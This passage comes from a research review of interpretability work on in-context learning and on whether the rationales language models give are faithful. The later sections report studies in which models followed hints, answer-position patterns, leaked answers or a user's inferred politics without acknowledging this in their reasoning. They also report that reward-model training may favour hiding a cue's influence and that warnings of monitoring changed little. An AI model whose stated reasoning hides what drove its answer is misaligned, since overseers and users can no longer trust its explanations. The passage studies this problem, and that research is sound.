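The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected and tested them on tasks with demonstrations, but selected induction heads on random tokens. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduced this bias. The result can reverse on another kind of task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. Ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters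 to chance performance and severely impaired one with 3 billion, while ablating other heads had little effect. Copying earlier patterns is probably more useful for predicting such sequences than for giving the opposite of a word.

The two kinds of head may also be stages of one development. In models from the Pythia family, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism. They did not test whether function vectors would still develop in a model trained without induction heads.

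### Instructions and demonstrations

An instruction can name a feature directly, which makes it the closest thing to a rationale in this line of work. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025). They used text that gave no information about the task in place of shuffled demonstrations. In the best models, the vectors raised accuracy on prompts with no demonstrations or instructions from below 20% to above 50%.

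Davidson and colleagues conclude that models use different but partly overlapping mechanisms for instructions and demonstrations. If a model represented a task the same way however it learned of it, the same heads should carry both kinds of vector. The top 20 heads for each kind had only 7 in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. This is still more overlap than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from about a thousand heads would share fewer than one on average.

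Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, as expected if they carry different information. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from the stronger intervention.

Instruction vectors were much more effective in instruction-trained models than in base models. Si and colleagues saw the same difference with written instructions in GPT-3, but their template rationales also worked on the base model. A rationale inside a demonstration may therefore work differently from an instruction.

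### Prompts with and without rationales

Studies of model internals provide far less evidence about rationales than about demonstrations. Yin and Steinhardt alone covered 12 models and 45 tasks, whereas the two experiments below that compare prompts with and without worked reasoning used three models in total, all on school mathematics. One reason is that a function vector comes from a single position, just before a short answer, but a model that imitates worked examples writes many tokens before answering. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) argues that this prevents researchers from applying the earlier methods directly to prompts with worked reasoning.

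The work on label words suggests that a label's activation can include information from a rationale that precedes it but not from one that follows. The answer-first rationales that helped Text-Davinci-002 on one of Ye and Durrett's tasks must therefore have worked in another way, perhaps through the labels of later demonstrations. None of the studies above traced such a mechanism.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, compared the activations that two prompts produced in Pythia models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. One prompt contained three worked examples and a problem from GSM8K, and the other contained only the problem. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. They then took the 20 entries that differed most between the two runs and copied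 them from the run with examples into the run without. This made the correct answer more likely in the larger model but had no reliable benefit in the smaller one.

The experiment doesn't show that the rationales caused this effect, because the plain prompt had no demonstrations at all. Three examples with answers but no working might have had the same effect. Randomly chosen entries also often did better than the top 20. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread widely, but the swaps may simply have been hard to interpret. They trained a separate dictionary for each kind of prompt, so entries with the same number need not mean the same thing.

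Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) make a better-matched comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 simple word problems using two prompts, each with one demonstration. One demonstration showed worked steps and the other gave only the answer, although the two also used different problems.

Researchers took the outputs of attention heads while the model was writing out its steps and patched them into the run with the direct-answer example, at the point where the model gives its answer. Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect, but patching a selected group moved the model's predictions towards those of the run with steps. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce the shift.

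Dura and colleagues then set the outputs of the selected heads to zero. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in three settings. The groups chosen by patching were selected for their effect on the whole distribution of predictions.

| Heads removed | Example with steps | Example with answer only | Bare equation, no example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 31.3 | 34.4 |
| Chosen by patching from the same problem | 0.0 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
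| Chosen by patching from another problem | 9.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Chosen by patching random activations | 12.5 | 6.3 | 18.8 |
| Chosen at random | 37.5 | 15.6 | 34.4 |

The heads matter for solving the problems, but they aren't specific to rationales, because removing them also ruined bare arithmetic. The gap between 0% and 12.5% is only four answers out of 32. Dura and colleagues say the heads support several functions, such as producing numbers and keeping the example separate from the question.

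A larger difficulty is that the model had written the steps itself, so by the end of the steps the patched activations may already have contained the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of writing a rationale from the effect of reading one, and neither did Si and colleagues' prompts.

*CoT Vectors* (2025) holds the answer constant while the reasoning is present or absent. It defines a vector by comparing the activations of the same answer tokens in both cases:

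vector = average of (activation with the reasoning − activation without it)

Averaging over many questions should keep what their rationales share and cancel what is specific to each question. But each rationale is still about the question being answered, so this method doesn't isolate the effect of reasons attached to earlier examples either.

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained transformers in a controlled setting and found attention heads devoted to repeating an operation step by step. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) reports that several heads write the answer at the same time, drawing it from the demonstrations, the question and the model's own steps. A rationale in a demonstration is thus one of several sources the model uses in parallel.

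To test how reading a rationale affects a model, researchers could add rationales about sentiment to one set of ambiguous reviews and rationales about topic to an identical set. Each prompt would end where the label belongs, so the model could not write its own rationale. Patching the label tokens' activations from the topic prompt into the sentiment prompt would show whether those activations carry the model's choice between sentiment and topic.

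### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

An intervention can also influence what a model learns. Concept ablation fine-tuning starts by finding directions for an unwanted concept, then projects them out of the activations while the model trains:

h' = h − VVᵀh

The columns of V are directions of length 1, at right angles to each other. Vᵀh measures how far the activation h extends along each direction, and multiplying the result by V gives the part to subtract. With a single direction, this is the projection used in amnesic probing.

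Suppose an activation has two numbers. Praise adds (1, 0) and a complaint subtracts it. A film topic adds (0.6, 0.8) and a restaurant topic subtracts it. To remove topic, we give V the single column v = (0.6, 0.8).

| Review | In training? | h | v·h | h' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, praise | Yes, label 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | (0.64, −0.48) |
| Restaurant, complaint | Yes, label 0 | (−1.6, −0.8) | −1.6 | (−0.64, 0.48) |
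| Restaurant, praise | No | (0.4, −0.8) | −0.4 | (0.64, −0.48) |
| Film, complaint | No | (−0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | (−0.64, 0.48) |

Without the projection, a linear classifier that starts from zero and trains on the first two reviews gets weights proportional to (2, 1). Its score for restaurant praise is 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.8 = 0, which favours neither label. With the projection, the classifier learns sentiment from the same ambiguous reviews. Its weights are proportional to (4, −3), and restaurant praise scores 4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.8 = 4, the same as film praise. The two scores stay equal when the projection is switched off after training, because these weights give topic no influence.

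Projecting out the topic direction also weakens sentiment by a fifth, because the two directions overlap. Taking the topic direction from the training reviews would be worse. The two training activations differ along (2, 1), which mixes sentiment and topic, and projecting out that direction would reduce both activations to (0, 0). The topic direction therefore has to come from other texts, or from a person who can recognise the concept. Like the marks on irrelevant evidence, the projection works by supplying information that the examples lack.

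A real network also has many layers and can combine features in ways that no single direction captures, so it may recover the concept from what remains. Researchers therefore need to test the model's behaviour. For the insecure-code data, they would remove directions linked to malice during training, then check whether the model answers unrelated questions harmlessly, with and without cues from the training prompts.

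Adding a direction during training can serve the same purpose as removing one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, directions for character traits that researchers can extract automatically from a written description. Adding the vector during fine-tuning supplies the trait from outside, so the model doesn't have to shift towards it to fit the data. Inoculation adapters seem to work similarly.

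## Whether a stated reason is the one the model used

A model trained on rationales that cite a text's topic may write "0, because this is about a restaurant" under every complaint about a meal and still choose the label for another reason. A rationale is faithful if it names the features that determined the model's output, correct if it gives a good reason for the right answer, and convincing if it persuades a reader. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision.

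Suppose a model is meant to classify reviews by sentiment but sorts them by topic. It labels "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us" as 0.

| Rationale for the label | Faithful? | Correct? | Convincing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review is about a restaurant | Yes | No | No |
| The writer complains about the food and the service | No | Yes | Yes |
| The writer says the meal made the family ill | No | No | Yes, to someone who hasn't read the review |

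In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five doctors and ten lay people rated answers that ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The doctors' ratings differed clearly between the models, while the lay raters liked all three about equally. The ChatGPT answers that doctors found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. Afolabi and colleagues treat the doctors' ratings as a measure of faithfulness, but a doctor can only judge whether an answer is medically sound, and finding out what produced the answer requires an experiment on the model.

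### Patterns that no rationale mentions

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) took tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems, and reordered the options in the demonstrations so that the correct answer was always (A). Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that features like this ordering systematically influenced the models' answers but were never mentioned in the models' reasoning.

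Both "choose the right answer" and "choose (A)" fit all the reordered demonstrations. A rationale based on the content of a question supports only the first rule. If the model still moves towards (A) when the right answer is elsewhere, it has picked up a feature of the demonstrations that is not mentioned in any rationale, so someone who read only the rationales would not know the model had learned it.

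Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested a similar pattern. They gave models easy questions as demonstrations, with a black square next to each correct option, and then a test question with a square next to an option that could be wrong. When the square changed a model's answer, a second model judged whether the reasoning described the square's influence. The table compares this cue with a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured an option.

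| Model | Described the professor's influence | Described the square's influence |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 47% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 25% |
| Best model without reasoning training | 13% | 3% |

The reasoning models mentioned the square, whose meaning they had to infer from the demonstrations, at most about half as often as they mentioned the professor. That may be because a pattern in examples is harder to put into words than an explicit opinion, or because an expert's view is a more respectable reason to give.

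Chua and Evans suggest that some training methods discourage models from admitting that a cue influenced their answer. For models without special reasoning training, developers often use a reward model that scores the whole response, including its reasoning. When the researchers used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model, it preferred responses that hid the cue's influence. This evidence is indirect because the researchers had no access to the developers' reward models.

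Afolabi and colleagues tested the positional pattern on the three newer models, using three demonstrations whose correct answer was always B and 100 test questions from MedQA, which follows the style of the US medical licensing exam. When the right answer was not B, the models chose B only 1–2% of the time. No explanation mentioned the position, but this doesn't count against the explanations because the position had almost no influence. The researchers suggest that newer models may be more robust or that the questions were too easy. The pattern was also short enough to occur by chance, since with five options, B would be correct three times in a row in 1 of 125 random orderings.

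### Whether models acknowledge hints

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option. This happened 10,276 times, excluding a hint that only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

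The reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases overall. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relationship to model size. It also varied by hint type and scoring method. The second method in the table accepted any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

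| Hint | Claude's judgement | Phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor is probably large because a response can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason for the answer. Nearly every model that followed the professor mentioned him, but only about half of the responses presented his opinion as a reason.

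Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's. Young used more explicit hints and a judge with a broader definition, and the provider may have updated the model. The higher rates therefore don't show that reasoning models became more candid between the two studies.

A keyword search found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression. But the prompt asked for exactly one option, so a model could also have left out the hint because it was answering briefly.

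Some switches to the hinted option are accidental. Chua and Evans found that models changed their answers about 1–5% of the time because of randomness or small changes to the prompt. Suppose 10% of a model's answers switch to the hinted option, but 2% would have switched to it without the hint. Then a fifth of the switches are accidental, and a model that reported every real influence and no false ones would score only 80%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. A model is unlikely to arrive at a particular wrong answer to such a question by chance.

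*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with cues that revealed a user's preferences instead of suggesting an answer. In one scenario about a county vote on resettling refugees, the model could learn the user's politics from the user's message or from a tool result. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

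Among answers that followed the preference, the researchers measured how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models stated this less often when the cue came from a tool than from a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Measured over all cases with a cue, every model also followed the preference without stating such a decision more often when the cue came from a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this second gap by at most 7 points.

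Each issue had two sides, so some answers could have matched the preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without the cue, but some of the remaining answers may still not have depended on the cue.

### Changing, removing and predicting

The hint experiments add a known feature and check whether the rationale mentions it. Researchers can also start from an explanation and test the feature it names.

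One way to test a stated reason is to change the feature it cites and see whether the output changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short function, randomNum(max, min). The model said randomNum(10, 2) returned values from 2 to 9, but the correct range was 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers' system renamed the two parameters a and b, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. This is good evidence that the parameter names had misled it.

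Such an edit produces a counterfactual pair, but it can change more than the intended feature. If a clean edit changes the output, the named feature matters, but the explanation may still leave out others. If the output stays the same, the named feature may still have mattered, because another feature may have been enough without it. For example, changing "soup" to "popcorn" in the restaurant review leaves the mention of the waiter, which still indicates the topic.

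Removing the feature has a similar weakness, since a diagnosis based on four symptoms may not change if any one of them is removed. Afolabi and colleagues asked models to quote the words in each medical question that supported each step of their reasoning, then hid the quoted words one step at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

They also found that removals turned a larger share of wrong answers right than of right answers wrong, and they interpret this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. For ChatGPT, the difference was 28 percentage points. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct, and its overall accuracy fell by two points. These figures imply that removals corrected about a third of its wrong answers and spoiled about 5% of its right ones. Removals spoiled more answers than they corrected, so this result is weak evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful.

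The prediction test asks whether a rationale helps a reader anticipate the model's output on a new case. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two rounds. The reader, who may be a person or another model, first sees the original input x, the model's answer y and a new input x′. In the second round, the reader also sees the explanation e:

prediction without the explanation = P(x, y, x′)

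prediction with the explanation = P(x, y, e, x′)

The explanation is useful if the second prediction is right more often than the first. Suppose the model that sorts by topic now receives a review praising a restaurant. A reader told that the earlier label was 0 "because this is about a restaurant" will correctly predict 0 again. A reader told that it was 0 "because the writer complains" will wrongly predict 1. If the new review praises a film instead, both readers will correctly predict 1, and the test won't show which rationale was faithful, so it needs new cases for which the possible reasons imply different labels.

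*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behavior for every model it evaluated. This average result doesn't show that most explanations are faithful. An explanation can improve a reader's predictions by teaching them about the subject, and a faithful explanation may bring no improvement if the reader could already predict the answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore treats improved prediction as a measure of usefulness.

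Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether access to a model's activations would help with prediction. None of the three tools they tried improved on reading the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually described both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

### Training for faithful rationales

Researchers can't simply collect faithful rationales from people, because people don't know what a model used. In December 2025, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka published a method in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* that constructs approximate ones from the model's own behaviour. They hid each word w of a text x in turn and measured the effect on the model's predicted label ŷ:

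influence of w = P(ŷ given x) − P(ŷ given x without w)

They then used the most influential word to build an explanation in one of three styles. For the negative sentence "I hate waking up early", the model had to name "hate", rewrite the sentence with "hate" hidden, or change "hate" to "love" to flip the label. They trained Tulu 2 models, which are versions of Llama 2, on 50,000 such explanations and 10,000 ordinary instruction examples.

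An explanation counted as faithful if the edit it implied changed the model's prediction. The table shows the percentage of explanations that were faithful when the model predicted the sentiment of tweets.

| Style | 7B, before | 7B, after | 13B, before | 13B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 12.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Hide the word | 10.2 | 27.1 | 11.0 | 20.4 |
| Replace the word | 17.3 | 24.1 | 30.3 | 59.5 |

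The score rose in 15 of 18 comparisons across three tasks, two models and three styles. Training on correct labels alone usually brought little or no improvement.

The constructed explanations for the 7B model changed its prediction only 34% of the time. There were two labels, and the researchers had chosen the word whose removal most reduced the prediction's probability, so hiding any other single word could not have done better. In most of the tweets, hiding one word was not enough to change the prediction. If training left this 34% maximum about the same, the model's score of 30%, which seems low, was close to the highest it could have reached.

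The improvement carried over between styles. For example, a model trained only to name words also got better at hiding and replacing them. Only the improvement in naming words transferred reliably to new tasks. After training on tweets, the 13B model's score for naming words rose by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news topics.

All three styles depend on finding an influential word, so transfer between them is weak evidence about free-text reasons. A model may also pick out "hate" because the word generally matters to sentiment, without using any information about its own decision. Training on influential words taken from a different model would help to separate these two explanations.

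Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models on free-form reasoning instead. They added cues to questions and rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict what the answer would have been without the cue. Their score combined the detection of real influence with the avoidance of false alarms:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised as such)

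Training raised this score by up to 35 points. On more varied new questions, such as the same question about a different substance, the second model's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The improvement also did not extend to cues that argued against an option instead of for it. The models seem to have learned mainly to report a particular kind of influence, rather than to explain themselves in general.

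Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models also improved at this on new sources of prompts and on planted hints. Training them in the broader skill of writing open-ended explanations had weaker and mixed results.

### Measuring use and faithfulness separately

Training a model on rationales can change its decisions as well as its explanations. Doi and colleagues computed the training loss only on the explanations, but the model's labels changed too. After the 13B model was trained to name influential words in news headlines, its faithfulness score rose from 18.5% to 28.1%, but its accuracy at identifying the topic fell from 81.5% to 59.7%. If the model also became less certain of its labels, they would have been easier to flip, which alone could have raised the faithfulness score.

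Training on rationales can also change which feature a model uses even if the rationales the model produces are unfaithful. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents on rationales about texture and measured the effect by counting which objects the agents chose, so the result doesn't depend on whether the agents' own sentences gave the real reasons for their choices.

Suppose a model follows sentiment on 90 of 100 reviews where sentiment and topic disagree, and always gives sentiment as its reason. After fine-tuning on ambiguous reviews with rationales about topic, it follows topic on 60 of the 100 and always gives topic as its reason. Its use of topic has risen from 10% to 60%, but its faithfulness, the share of rationales that name the feature its label matched, has fallen from 90% to 60%. Reading only the rationales would suggest that the model had switched completely, and measuring only faithfulness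 would suggest that the training had failed.

Conversely, Hase and Potts point out that a model trained with their method may remain just as deferential to a supposed Stanford professor, because they rewarded it for reporting a cue's influence and not for resisting it. None of these faithfulness studies measured both which of two competing features a model used after training on rationales and whether its own rationales named that feature. Researchers could get a first estimate of both from the same disambiguating cases by checking which feature predicts each label the model gives, and then whether the accompanying rationale names that feature.
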